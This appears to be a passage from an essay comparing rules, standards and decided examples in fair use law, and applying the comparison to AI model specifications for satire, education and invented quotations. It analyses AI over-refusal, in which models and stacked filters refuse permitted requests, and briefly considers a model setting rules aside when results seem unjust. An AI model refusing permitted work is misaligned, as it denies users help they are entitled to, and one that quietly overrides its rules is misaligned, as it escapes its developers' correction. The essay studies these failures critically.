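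Elkin-Koren and Netanel (2020), in *Transplanting Fair Use Across the Globe*, report that Israel's Ministry of Justice defended the new law partly by arguing that worthy uses were too varied for a legislature to list. This is an example of the difficulty Kaplow identifies in writing rules. Section 19 of the new law is nearly a translation of section 107 of the US Copyright Act. An American copyright industry group objected that Israel lacked the precedents that limit fair use, and that people might treat the new text as "a free ticket to copy".

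To test this prediction, Elkin-Koren and Netanel gathered all 55 reported Israeli fair use rulings from the law's first ten years and compared them with 185 American rulings from the same period. Israeli courts found fair use in 16 rulings (29%), and American courts in 90 (49%). The Israeli courts, which lacked precedents, were stricter, contrary to the industry group's prediction.

Israeli judges seem to have kept using the approach they already knew. The new law permits uses for purposes "such as" those it lists. In 19 rulings the judge found that the defendant's purpose was not on the list, and the defendant lost 17 of them. The judges in these 19 rulings never considered whether the purpose resembled a listed one. In 38% of all rulings, the judge did not expressly apply any of the four factors. Defendants who had failed to credit the author lost in 21 of 22 cases, although section 19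 doesn't mention credit. Judges cited American fair use precedent in only two rulings.

The win rates are weak evidence about the effect of the wording. Elkin-Koren and Netanel think American courts would have rejected most of the claims that failed in Israel, some of which they call spurious. The American rate was also unstable, falling from 64% in 2014–2016 to 36% in 2016–2018. The evidence on how judges reasoned is better, because it comes from their own opinions. It suggests that people given a new standard without examples apply it according to their old habits. A model trained on a closed list might do the same after its developer rewrites the list as a standard, but the behavior of Israeli judges is limited evidence for that.

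Regulations defining particular fair uses would have helped, but no justice minister had issued any by 2020. Israel's Supreme Court supplied a prominent example in 2019, when it held that a coffee company's mockery of Nespresso's George Clooney commercials was fair use.

### Federal judges and GPT-5 on the same case

Countries differ in too many ways for comparisons like these to isolate the effect of a rule or a standard. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann (2024) tried to isolate it with an experiment on 61 US federal judges. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5, OpenAI's latest model at the time.

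The judges read about a woman who was badly hurt in a car that her friend was driving. A court had valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied.

Klerman and Spamann varied three things, which gave eight versions of the case:

- The court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time.
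- The accident happened in Kansas while both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- Either the injured woman or the driver was the more sympathetic character. In some versions, for example, one of them was a paramedic, and in others a drug dealer.

Each judge had 50 minutes, a memorandum from each side and the full text of the legal sources. GPT-5 received the same materials, and Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times.

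| Test | Result the law required | Judges who followed it | GPT-5 runs that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Rule | No cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Standard | Cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| Standard | No cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| Total | | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |

The judges did better under the rule (10 of 13) than under the standard (22 of 48), but with only 13 judges in the rule group, the difference is borderline statistically significant. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5. The GPT-5 result matches an earlier experiment in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), in which GPT-4o followed precedent in a war crimes appeal regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. Law students had done the same, but professional judges were swayed by sympathy.

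Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100% on the car accident, but other models were less reliable: Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75% and GPT-4.1 50%. Like the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick did better under the rule than under the standard. GPT-4.1 followed the standard every time and never followed the rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the two people lived, so its 50% score was not the result of guessing. A developer who measured only whether GPT-4.1 gave the same answer each time would have rated it highly and missed its failure to follow the rule.

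The perfect scores are weaker evidence about standards than they seem. In the experiment, the standard had a single correct answer, and the materials included two South Dakota cases with the same kind of answer. Klerman and Spamann acknowledge that the standard had arguably turned into a rule. GPT-5 was applying a standard with two closely matching decided examples and arguments from both sides. A model asked for a satirical song usually has neither. Posner and Saran mention tests by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme in which some earlier models gave conflicting answers to the same question in up to half of the hypothetical disputes.

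The comparison between Wyoming and South Dakota does not isolate the form of the law either, because the two states' tests also differ in substance. Wyoming's test depends on where the accident happened, and South Dakota's on where people live. A judge who simply thinks that the place of an accident should matter will therefore appear to follow the law in Wyoming but not in South Dakota. Posner and Saran also concede that 200 runs of one model are more like 200 answers from one person than answers from 200 people.

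### Whether judges were right to depart from the law

Posner and Saran doubt that every departure was a mistake. Under the South Dakota standard, judges consider several connections, including where the injury happened, and have some discretion to prefer the better law. On that reading, a judge who chose the law of the place of the accident may have been using that discretion.

They also suggest that some judges were trying to do justice. Under the standard, 17 of 23 judges departed from the designed answer when it would have capped the victim's damages, but only 9 of 25 did so when it would have compensated her in full. Two judges even avoided the cap under Wyoming's rule by invoking an exception for public policy. Kansas's supreme court struck down the cap in 2019, after the experiment ended, so these judges arguably anticipated its decision. In a lecture covered in the University of Chicago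 Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students apply rules as rigidly as AI models do, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

This is a serious argument, because following the words of any text will eventually defeat its purpose in some case. But the judges' decisions in this experiment do little to support departing from the text. Of the 26 judges who departed from the standard's designed answer, 14 made a mistake about where the two people lived, usually by counting the driver's move to another state after the accident. The nine who wrongly applied the cap left the victim with less money, so the amount she received depended heavily on which judge she got.

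A model's departures from the rules would also be harder to correct than a judge's, since a model that learns to set a rule aside when the result seems unjust may do so in thousands of conversations before anyone notices. It seems better to write the discretion into the text, by using a standard where judgement is needed and stating each rule's purpose. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to guide a model when the written rules do not settle a case, including analogy with earlier decisions and interpretation in light of general principles. A developer can authorise these methods openly and then check whether the model uses them only where it should.

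### A procedure for choosing the form

A developer can combine these forms within one exception, as copyright laws often do. Ecuador's law lists uses that are presumptively allowed if they pass a test of several factors, and it lets unlisted uses qualify too. The American statute has specific exceptions alongside fair use, 15 by the film industry's count.

For an AI model, the choice could go as follows:

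1. Sort real requests into types, as Samuelson did with fair use cases, and count them. A rare type seldom justifies the work of writing a list, so leave it to the standard unless the stakes are very high.
2. For each common type, compare the harm of wrongly helping with the harm of wrongly refusing. If wrongly helping is much worse, list the permitted cases and refuse the rest. If wrongly refusing is worse, list the forbidden cases and allow the rest, or use a standard.
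3. Draft a few conditions and try them on requests whose right answers people agree on. If the conditions sort nearly all of them correctly, a closed list will work. If people agree on the answers but can't state conditions that produce them, use decided examples with reasons. If the requests have little in common, rely mainly on a standard.
4. Try to cheat the draft. A condition that a user can meet by typing a word, such as "satire" or "teacher", should not settle the answer. Replace it with something the model can see or control, or let the standard decide how much the word is worth.

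A closed list is harder to game when its items depend on facts that users can't change. A user can add the label "satire" to the first line of a speech and delete it later, but can't change whether someone is a prime minister or a private citizen. A standard is harder to satisfy by formula, but a persistent user can argue that a request meets it.

A specification that combines a closed list, a standard and decided examples should also state the order in which the model applies them. The model should first follow the list in the cases it covers. For other requests, it should look for a decided example whose reasoning also applies to the request, and if there is none, weigh the considerations in the standard. Without a stated order, the model might use the standard to justify an exception to a firm refusal on the list, or treat the list as complete and refuse everything else, as Israeli judges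 tended to do.

The rule on invented quotations should use a closed list for news stories. A false quotation in a news story can do real damage, the requests are much alike, and users can easily claim that a quotation is only a placeholder. The list might permit an invented quotation only if the model marks it as a placeholder inside the quotation itself, or if the speaker is fictional. The reporter covering the airport strike would then get a clearly marked placeholder for the chief executive's apology. The reporter could still delete the mark, but would have to do so deliberately.

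Satire needs both a short list and a standard. Parodies of serving politicians are probably common and usually harmless, so the list can allow obvious cases, such as a national office-holder announcing something impossible, like a prime minister declaring war on the weather. A believable resignation speech would not qualify under the list, even with "satire" written at the top, so the model would have to weigh how many readers it might fool.

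The list doesn't cover the film star's song either, and the decided example about the finance minister's dog doesn't settle it, because a tax return is a private matter. The model therefore has to apply the standard. It should probably write the song if the boast is absurd, and leave out any specific claim of tax evasion that a listener might believe.

A list suits education worst, because lessons vary so much and a model can't check who is a teacher. A standard with several decided examples works better. One example could be the rent control debate, which the model should write if the lines stick to positions the party leaders have taken in public and the script is labeled as an exercise. Neither condition depends on whether the user really teaches sixteen-year-olds.

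## How each form discourages permitted uses

A chilling effect is the loss of permitted activity through fear of breaking a rule. An AI model can cause one by refusing things that its specification permits, or by leading users to stop asking for them. Closed lists, standards and decided examples can all have this effect. Better wording is only part of the remedy, because the size of the penalties also matters.

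### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a person gains B from a use and loses L if a court rules it unlawful. On average, the use leaves them worse off when the chance of that ruling times L exceeds B. With B = 10 and L = 100, they should abstain if the chance is above 10%. Even someone who is 85% sure the use is lawful and has no special dislike of risk would therefore abstain, because the expected loss is 0.15 × 100 = 15 and the gain is only 10.

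The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose its developer penalises a wrong permission by 9 points and a wrong refusal by 1. If q is the probability that the exception applies, answering has an expected penalty of 9 × (1 − q) and refusing has an expected penalty of q. The two are equal when q is 0.9, so the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. If a wrong permission costs k times as much as a wrong refusal, then:

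confidence needed to answer = k ÷ (k + 1)

That gives 50% when the penalties are equal, 75% at three to one and 99% at ninety-nine to one.

Suppose a model receives 100 requests for satire that it can't tell apart, and the exception permits 85 of them. If it loses nine points for each request it wrongly answers and one point for each it wrongly refuses, answering them all loses 15 × 9 = 135 points and refusing them all loses 85. The model therefore scores best by refusing every request, including the 85 that are permitted.

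The developer could lower the ratio to three to one, which would reduce the penalty for answering everything to 45 points. Or the developer could make the boundary clearer. Suppose better wording lets the model separate the requests into a group of 60, of which 57 are permitted, and a group of 40, of which 28 are permitted. Its confidence that a request is permitted is then 95% for the first group and 70% for the second. Even if the ratio stays at nine to one, the model answers the 60 and refuses the 40, so wrong refusals fall from 85 to 28, with three wrong permissions.

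A ratio of nine to one may be reasonable. If a false quotation does nine times as much harm as a missing joke, a model that is 85% sure a request is permitted should still refuse it. But developers have reasons to set the ratio too high. If a fake quotation spreads, newspapers can report it and name the developer, while a user who is refused a comic speech usually just closes the window.

### The classroom guidelines of 1976

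When Congress wrote section 107, it declined to define educational copying more exactly and encouraged educators, authors and publishers to negotiate an interpretation. Their guidelines let a teacher hand out copies of a prose excerpt of up to 1,000 words or 10% of the work, whichever is less. The teacher must have decided to use the excerpt so late that there was no time to ask for permission, and may not copy it again in later terms.

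The negotiators wrote that the guidelines stated "the minimum and not the maximum standards of educational fair use". Anyone who stayed within their numerical limits would be safe, and anyone who exceeded them could still rely on the four factors. In principle, a list like this can't discourage permitted uses, because it only adds certainty.

Many universities nevertheless treated the guidelines' minimum as the maximum. In *Copyright, Fair Use, and the Challenge for Universities*, Kenneth Crews examined the copyright policies of 98 American research universities and concluded that most were too conservative. Crews (1992) reported in *Copyright Law, Libraries, and Universities* that most research universities had made the guidelines their official policy. New York University helped spread the guidelines when it settled an infringement claim in 1983 on terms based on them. According to the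 *Expert Report of Kenneth D. Crews, J.D., Ph.D* (2009), the settlement dropped the language about minimum standards.

Crews wrote that report for lawyers defending a university, at $250 an hour, but his survey began years earlier as doctoral research. The survey's main limitation is that it covers universities' written policies, not what professors did. Some professors presumably never read the policies and copied whatever they liked.

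B and L explain only part of this caution, because Congress had already lowered L for universities. As Crews points out, a court must waive statutory damages if staff of a nonprofit educational institution had reasonable grounds to believe their copying was fair use. A university could still face a lawsuit and an injunction, but it had less to fear than a film studio.

Crews suggests a more ordinary reason in the University of Illinois Library's *Kenny Crews Dispels Copyright Guideline Myths*. Policy writers want to get the job done, and the guidelines gave them an easy answer that seemed official because it appeared in a congressional report. A drafter who adds a few safe cases to an AI model's exception should expect the same, because whoever writes the grader's instructions or a summary for staff will find those cases much easier to copy than the sentence covering all other cases.

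The rule against repeat use shows the harm such limits can do. Northwestern University applied a version of it to readings that its library put online. One professor wanted to reuse a single chapter from an out-of-print book, but the licence would have cost $241.95. The professor chose another reading, so the students missed the chapter and the copyright owner earned nothing. In another case, a publisher asked $23.10 for a one-page table from a 333-page book. These cases are better evidence of behaviour than a policy document because they involve actual decisions, but they are only anecdotes.

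The guidelines have since lost influence. In 2009, Crews found little sign that universities were applying them to online readings. But JCCC, a community college, still lists the 1,000-word and 10% figures in its fair use guidance, with a note that the rules are only guidelines.

### The 10% limit in the Georgia State case

In April 2008, three academic publishers sued officials of Georgia State University over book excerpts that professors had posted online for their students. The trial judge, Orinda Evans, adopted a numerical test for the third factor, the amount taken, which favoured the university if the excerpt was no more than 10% of the book, or one chapter of a book with at least ten. She found that 43 of the 48 uses she examined were fair.

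In *Cambridge University Press v. J.L. Albert* (2014), the appeal court rejected the benchmark as "improper" and told the judge to look at each excerpt individually. The university argued that 10% was only a starting point, but the court replied that the benchmark had worked as a "substantive safe harbor". The court also refused the publishers' request to treat the 1976 guidelines as limits, quoting their statement that they set minimum, not maximum, standards for fair use.

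Judge Evans then tried weighting the four factors at 25%, 5%, 30% and 40%, with adjustments for unusually strong or weak findings, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Cambridge University Press v. Becker*. The appeal court also rejected that method. In her final ruling, in March 2020, she found 37 uses fair and 11 unfair.

The final ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, *Cambridge University Press v. Becker* (2020), allows a rough test of how well a 10% limit would have worked as a closed list, because its headnotes give the share of the book copied in each use. A flat 10% limit would have matched the judge's decision in 16 of the first 25 uses, whereas answering "fair" every time would have matched it in 18. The limit would have permitted six excerpts that she held to be infringing, the smallest of them 2.80% of the book, and forbidden three that she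 held fair, the largest of them 20.79%.

The 1976 numbers would have worked even worse as a maximum. The shortest of the 25 excerpts was 11 pages long, well over 1,000 words, so a university that treated the guidelines as a maximum would have forbidden all 25, including the 18 that were fair. Those 18 refusals would have been its only errors. The 10% limit wrongly permitted more excerpts than it wrongly refused, so a limit can also be too loose.

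Percentages did badly because the share of a work that was copied mattered less than demand for licences. The 2.80% excerpt lost mainly because many people paid for licensed digital copies of it. The 20.79% excerpt contained the heart of the book, but the publisher sold no digital licence for it at the time.

The standard has problems too. The lawsuit lasted almost twelve years, and Publishers Weekly's *Publishers Escape Fee Award as GSU E-Reserves Case Finally Ends* reports two reversals before the third ruling. Judge Evans estimated demand from the publishers' permissions income, information that a professor choosing next week's reading doesn't have. A standard discourages people most when it depends on facts they can't know. If an exception for invented quotations depended on how widely the user later shared them, a model could never tell whether it applied.

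### Paying for permission nobody needed

Standards discourage permitted uses by leaving people unsure what is permitted. In *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, the law professor James Gibson (2007) imagines a documentary maker filming a homeless man in Cleveland who sings two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song while holding a copy of *Newsweek* in front of the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. She may have a good fair use argument for including the song, the magazine and the building, but Gibson expects her to seek a licence for each anyway.

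Even if a film-maker is willing to risk a lawsuit, somebody else in the chain probably won't be. Distributors and broadcasters want insurance against lawsuits, and insurers told film-makers on their application forms to consider "the likelihood of any claim or litigation", whether or not the claim had merit. Gibson gives the example of *Tarnation*, a film that reportedly cost $218 to make and needed another $230,000 in licence fees before a distributor would take it. Book publishers responded to the same uncertainty by setting their own limits, letting authors quote anywhere from 100 to 1,000 words without permission. So under a standard, the people most afraid of a lawsuit can end up writing closed lists.

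A request to an AI model can also face several layers of checks, which together may block many permitted requests even if no single layer looks especially strict. Suppose the model, a safety filter and the app company's instructions each let through 90% of permitted requests, and their mistakes are independent. Only about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of permitted requests then get an answer.

Gibson's main argument is that unnecessary licences change the law, a process he calls "doctrinal feedback". Under the fourth factor, courts consider whether people normally pay for that kind of use. In his example, a user with an 80% chance of winning buys a licence to be safe. Others do the same, and after a few years a regular market in such licences exists. A court then sees a market that unlicensed use would harm, and the chance of winning falls to 20%. For uses that were once completely safe, the chance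 falls to about 80%, so people start to buy licences for those too.

These percentages are illustrations, and Gibson did not measure the process. The Georgia State rulings support its last step. Judge Evans mostly found fair use where publishers offered no digital licence or few people bought one, and the appeal court accepted that a use is less fair when there is an easy way to pay for it. It added that the calculation would change if publishers entered the market for digital excerpts. But the case doesn't show the other half of Gibson's argument, that the licence market grew out of excessive caution.

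Critics have found some limits to the feedback. *Rights Accretion Redux* (Gibson, 2020) accepts Wendy Gordon's point that some fair uses rest on values other than the market, such as privacy at home, so they should remain fair even when a new way to pay for them appears. It also cites an appeal court that refused to let copyright owners capture parody, news reporting and other transformative uses simply by selling licences for them.

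Gibson concedes less to scholars who find fair use predictable. He notes that even in Sag's data, a defendant needs several favourable facts to reach an 87% chance of winning. With B = 10 and L = 100, that chance is still too low to justify the use. Gibson says he consistently tells his consulting clients to buy a licence, even when he is fairly confident they would win in court. He also corrects his earlier emphasis on risk aversion, arguing that legal fees, injunctions and high damages would deter even someone who is indifferent to risk. Much of the benefit of winning also goes to other people, who can rely on the ruling for free.

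A developer could create a similar loop by treating a model's past behaviour as evidence of what its exception permits. If early versions refused most requests for satire about film stars, and a grader was trained on those answers to recognise a normal response, it would mark down a later version that wrote the satire. Training on those grades would make the model more likely to refuse, and its refusals would then be used as evidence in the next round.

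### What artists and scholars report

Surveys suggest that copyright worries lead many scholars and artists to avoid or abandon work. In 2010 the International Communication Association, a scholarly society, published *Clipping Our Own Wings*, a survey of its members. Nearly a third of respondents had avoided certain research subjects because of copyright worries, and about a fifth had abandoned research already under way. The College Art Association surveyed American artists and art scholars a few years later, and about a third said they had avoided or abandoned work for the same reason.

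These shares are large, but they are self-reported. Members with a copyright grievance may have been more likely to respond, and nobody checked whether the abandoned projects would have been lawful, so some respondents may have been right to stop. Gibson cites two studies from 2005, one of documentary makers and one of the wider creative community, that found overcautious licensing even where the fair use claim was strong. Those studies better address whether the uses were lawful, but they also rely heavily on what creators chose to report.

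The surveys are good evidence that people feel discouraged and fair evidence that they act on it. But the surveys can't show which form of rule causes this, because all the respondents worked under the same mixture of a vague statute, informal limits and cautious employers.

### When most of the precedents are refusals

A collection of decided examples can make people more cautious than the rule requires if most of the examples are refusals, even though examples should reduce uncertainty. Courts reject fair use more often than they accept it, and successful unlicensed uses tend to go unnoticed. Gibson observes that people who rely on fair use keep quiet to avoid a lawsuit, while copyright owners have a strong incentive to publicise the licences they sell.

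People also read refusals too broadly. In 1991 a court ruled against Kinko's, a chain of copy shops that sold students packs of photocopied book chapters. The court stressed that Kinko's copied for profit, took substantial parts of the books and competed with their sales. It judged each excerpt separately and declined the publishers' request to ban all such anthologies. Even so, Crews warned that cautious administrators might conclude that every anthology needed permission, and called such conclusions "serious misreadings". He did not count how many universities made the mistake.

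A model could misread a refusal in the same way. Suppose its only decided example about business leaders is a refusal to invent an apology by the airport's chief executive for use in a news story. It might learn that business leaders are off limits and refuse a sketch in which the same executive apologises to the clouds for the noise. A permitted example about the same person would show that the news story was the problem.

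Some communities have responded by publishing their own examples of normal practice. In 2005, several film-makers' organisations issued the *Documentary Filmmakers' Statement of Best Practices in Fair Use*. Patricia Aufderheide led the project with help from Peter Jaszi. The statement gives a principle and its limits for each of four common situations, including when a camera accidentally captures music or pictures while filming something else.

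In 2007 Gibson thought that cooperation of this kind was close to hopeless. One film-maker who refuses to buy licences gains little if everyone else keeps paying, and insurers and broadcasters would also have to agree. By 2020 he happily admitted that he had been wrong, because insurers had accepted the statement. The statement may have made film-makers a little surer of being in the right, but insurance helped more by reducing what they stood to lose.

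The statement is a promising example, but its effect hasn't been measured. Gibson thinks it has had a real impact on documentaries but gives no figures, and he doesn't know how far similar codes have changed other fields. Courts decided some cases in favour of users in those years, which may also have reassured insurers.

Such statements are also biased, because the people who write them want to use other people's work. The 1976 negotiators included copyright owners, which probably made their numerical limits stricter. The Association of Research Libraries' *Code of Best Practices in Fair Use for Academic and Research Libraries* rejects even rules of thumb, on the ground that fair use requires reasoning about each case. A developer could ask satirists, teachers and reporters to describe requests they consider routine, then ask people harmed by fake quotations which ones they object to. The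 remaining examples would be more trustworthy than a list from either group alone.

### Automated removal

Automated enforcement can make a cautious rule much more damaging. Under a 1998 American law, an online platform avoids liability for its users' infringements if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains. Suppose one user's video earns the platform a cent, and losing a lawsuit over it would cost $10,000. On average, the platform would profit from keeping the video only if the chance of losing were below one in a million. It therefore has little reason to examine the complaint, and software can send millions of complaints.

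Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined such complaints in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They randomly sampled more than 1,800 of over 108 million removal requests in Lumen, a public archive. About 4% targeted material that clearly didn't match the work in the complaint, which would amount to some 4.5 million requests across the whole set. About 28% raised questions about their validity.

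This study uses real requests to measure how complainants behave, but it doesn't show how much lawful material disappeared. Almost all the requests went to Google's web search, so the rates may differ on platforms that host videos. A mismatch is also a cruder mistake than a wrong judgement about fair use, and better software could fix it without understanding satire.

Penalties for wrongful removal can reduce the removal of lawful material. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested this in *Using Experimental Evidence to Improve Delegated Enforcement* (2022), a laboratory experiment in which some participants played platforms and others played creators. Without an outside check, platforms removed too much lawful material and creators complained too little. When creators could take a removal to an independent arbiter, and the platform had to pay if it had been wrong, platforms removed less lawful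 material and creators contested more removals.

Participants in a laboratory play for small sums and face no real lawsuits, so the size of the effect may differ outside it. But the experiment measures choices rather than opinions, and the result matches the arithmetic. It also suggests a remedy for AI models. A developer could give users a simple way to contest a refusal, have a person review a sample, and count each overturned refusal against the model.

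### Users who stop asking

In the experiment, creators gave up on complaints they could have won. Users of an AI model may also give up after a few refusals. A developer can count the refusals directly, but there is much less evidence that users give up.

The nearest behavioural evidence comes from research on surveillance. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when news broke about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell abruptly, even though reading the articles was lawful. The study shows that people can stop looking for permitted information without anyone refusing them. But fear of the government is a stronger motive than irritation with a chatbot, and other events may have affected the traffic, so the study is little help in estimating how many users a refusal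 would drive away.

Users can also learn a false rule from a refusal. Gibson describes the notice at the end of American football broadcasts, which claims to forbid even unauthorised "descriptions, or accounts of the game". He suspects that viewers who hear such claims often enough come to think copyright forbids more than it does, though he has not tested this. A model would mislead users in the same way if it declined the strike story by saying that it never writes quotations for real people. A teacher who reads that answer may never ask for the rent control debate. The model should say that it won't invent a quotation for a news report, and offer the marked placeholder.

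A model can look better than it is when users stop making requests it would refuse. Suppose users each make one permitted request for satire in a month, 1,000 in total, and the model refuses 300, a refusal rate of 30%. If 200 of the refused users give up and everyone else repeats their request the next month, the model receives 800 requests and refuses 100. Its refusal rate falls to 12.5% even though its behavior hasn't changed.

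A developer could test for the second chilling effect by giving a random group of users a version of the model that applies the exception more generously, then comparing how often both groups ask for satire, lessons and news drafts over the following months. If users of the stricter version ask less and less often, the difference between the groups measures the effect.

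## Writing exceptions for satire, education and news

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that frontier developers around the world now publish behaviour specifications but have little independent guidance on writing them. Once developers have chosen a form for an exception, they can still learn how to word it from the published specifications, which contain many exceptions for teaching, art and news.

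The Model Spec passages below come from the October 2025 version. They show ways of writing an exception but may not match the current wording, because OpenAI has revised the document three times since. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the latest revision, which reorganised the guidance around five values in October 2026.

### Say what the rule protects

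An exception is easier to apply if the drafter first writes down what the rule is for. OpenAI does this for the exception that lets a model translate, summarise or correct otherwise forbidden text if the user has supplied it. OpenAI's reason is that someone who already has the text can do little more harm with a translation of it. That reason helps with cases the drafter didn't foresee. If a user gives only the title of a bomb-making manual and asks for a summary, the user may not have the text at all, so the reason for the exception is missing. (The Model Spec also rules this case out expressly.)

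Anthropic also relies more on reasons than it once did. According to The Decoder, its earlier constitution was basically a list of principles, but the company concluded that Claude also needed to understand why certain behaviour matters. Anthropic now wants models "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules", and reserves rigid rules for a few absolute prohibitions.

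The rule on invented quotations could begin like this:

> This rule exists to keep readers from believing that a person said something they never said. It does not protect public figures from ridicule.

The second sentence matters as much as the first because without it, a model might refuse a harsh joke about a minister to protect the minister's reputation. Damage to the minister's reputation may be a real harm, but this rule is meant to prevent a different one.

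### Ask questions that the conversation can answer

Sag's results already suggested basing conditions on visible facts. A model can check whether its own draft makes a claim about the person that a reader could believe, but it can't see how much harm a quotation would cause.

OpenAI makes a similar substitution in its rule against political manipulation. Manipulation is hard to recognise, so the rule depends on whether the content targets a specific person or demographic group. The model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the audience is the general public, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities. Targeting is easier to recognise, but it is an imperfect substitute because a speech to the whole country can be manipulative and a leaflet for first-time voters can be harmless.

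In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI describes a good test for a draft. One reader should be able to take a realistic request and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rule, even if some judgement remains at the margins. Before training anything, a developer can give five colleagues the draft exception and the same 20 requests, and ask each to decide every request alone. If they split three to two on the airport apology, the text probably needs work. OpenAI lists passages that reasonable people interpret differently as one of the usual reasons for revising the Model Spec.

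### Decide what a stated purpose is worth

Two examples in the OpenAI text seem to conflict. In one, a user who claims to run a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should take this at face value and list common methods, without detailed instructions. In the other, a 41-year-old man with two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments but not tailor them to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by posing as the person they wanted to persuade.

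The two answers make sense together if one asks what a liar would gain. A thief who poses as a shopkeeper gets a list without instructions, and OpenAI accepts that some people will misuse it. A campaigner who poses as the father of two would get exactly what the rule forbids. The exception for invented quotations can use the same idea:

> Judge the text the user wants, not the user's description of it. A stated purpose may decide the answer only when the text would do little harm even if the user were lying.

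Some evidence, such as a humour magazine's instructions to the model, is worth more than the user's word because a user can't easily fake it. The request itself is often the best evidence. Someone who asks for "satire" and then tells the model to remove every sign of a joke has shown that the text is meant to be taken as real. Details such as the age of a class prove little, since anyone can make them up, but they help the model write a better lesson.

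### Say what happens when the evidence is balanced

The 2025 OpenAI text contains two tie-breakers. When two of its highest-level rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. When a request is ambiguous and some reasonable readings of it are acceptable, the model should assume the best. Each is sensible for its own purpose, but they can give opposite results for the same request. A model could refuse to write a satirical speech because it sees a conflict between rules, or write it because it sees an ambiguous request. An exception should therefore have its own tie-breaker.

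The tie-breaker doesn't have to be a choice between answering and refusing. In September 2025, OpenAI changed its refusal style to "safe completion", which aims for more helpful and open answers near a safety boundary. A user who asks for an explicit story about two people on a train, for example, gets a steamy story without the explicit parts. The equivalent for invented quotations would be:

> If the considerations are evenly balanced, write the closest version that a stranger would recognise as invented, and tell the user what you changed.

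Replacing real people with fictional ones can become a polite way of refusing. If a teacher asks for a debate between two living party leaders and gets one between two fictional leaders, much of the lesson is lost. Developers who measure over-refusal should count such answers as partial refusals.

### Name the limits that no exception overrides

OpenAI sorts risky content into three groups according to how far context can excuse it:

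- **Prohibited content**, which means sexual content involving minors, is never acceptable, even as a translation of the user's own text.
- **Restricted content**, such as weapons instructions and sensitive personal data, may appear only when the user has supplied it and wants it transformed.
- **Sensitive content**, such as gore, may appear in suitable contexts, including medicine and history.

This arrangement settles in advance whether a good purpose can make a difference. A historian who asks for a precise methamphetamine recipe gets the same general overview as everyone else. The limits still need exact definitions. For instance, the ban on sexual content involving minors allows factual, non-graphic sex education.

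A drafter should also decide who can lift a limit. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October revision moved the guidance on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where users can override it with an explicit instruction. He regrets the change, though he mentions an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference.

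For invented quotations, two limits are probably enough:

> No exception permits an invented quotation that gives false instructions about voting or an emergency, or one that readers would mistake for a real confession to a crime.

Each additional ban, such as one on jokes about illness or religion, would also forbid some legitimate satire, regardless of context.

### Exceptions in the published documents

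Most of the exceptions that OpenAI and Anthropic have written for education, art and news are standards:

| Document | Subject | Exception | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Erotica and gore | Permitted in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate" | Standard |
| OpenAI | Violent extremism | Permits "critical, discouraging, or factual discussions" in contexts like news reporting, historical analysis or education | Standard |
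| OpenAI | Hateful content | Permits depictions in "critical, analytical, or otherwise educational contexts" that do not endorse the hatred | Standard |
| OpenAI | Weapons instructions and private data | Permits only the transformation of text that the user supplied | Closed list |
| OpenAI | Extremist propaganda for study | Permits one labelled quotation with a critical explanation | Decided example |
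| Askell and Carlsmith | Fiction about crime and similar subjects | Weighs the value of creative work against the risk that someone will use the information for harm | Standard |
| Askell and Carlsmith | Help for journalists | Asks Claude to source and check facts as an exemplary journalist would | Standard |

The exception for erotica and gore works much like the opening of section 107. It names some purposes, keeps the list open with "or other", and relies mainly on the word "appropriate" to set the limits. The exception for extremism helps a model more because it also describes the kind of answer allowed. A model can't confirm that a user works in news, but it can check whether its own text is factual or critical. The provision on journalists would help with the strike story, since an exemplary journalist wouldn't make up the chief executive's apology.

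None of these exceptions mentions satire. The closest example in the October 2025 text has a short, balding computer science professor ask for a roast and get jokes about his height and hairline. Because he is making fun of himself, the example gives little guidance on jokes about other people.

The propaganda example is the most useful one for a drafter. A user asks to see extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", with an explanation of why such language is harmful. OpenAI gives a right answer and a wrong one, both quoting the same sentence. The right answer identifies it as a line from an antisemitic leaflet and explains how it dehumanises people. The wrong answer says only that it was a common slogan at the time. The framing therefore determines whether an answer that quotes the sentence is acceptable.

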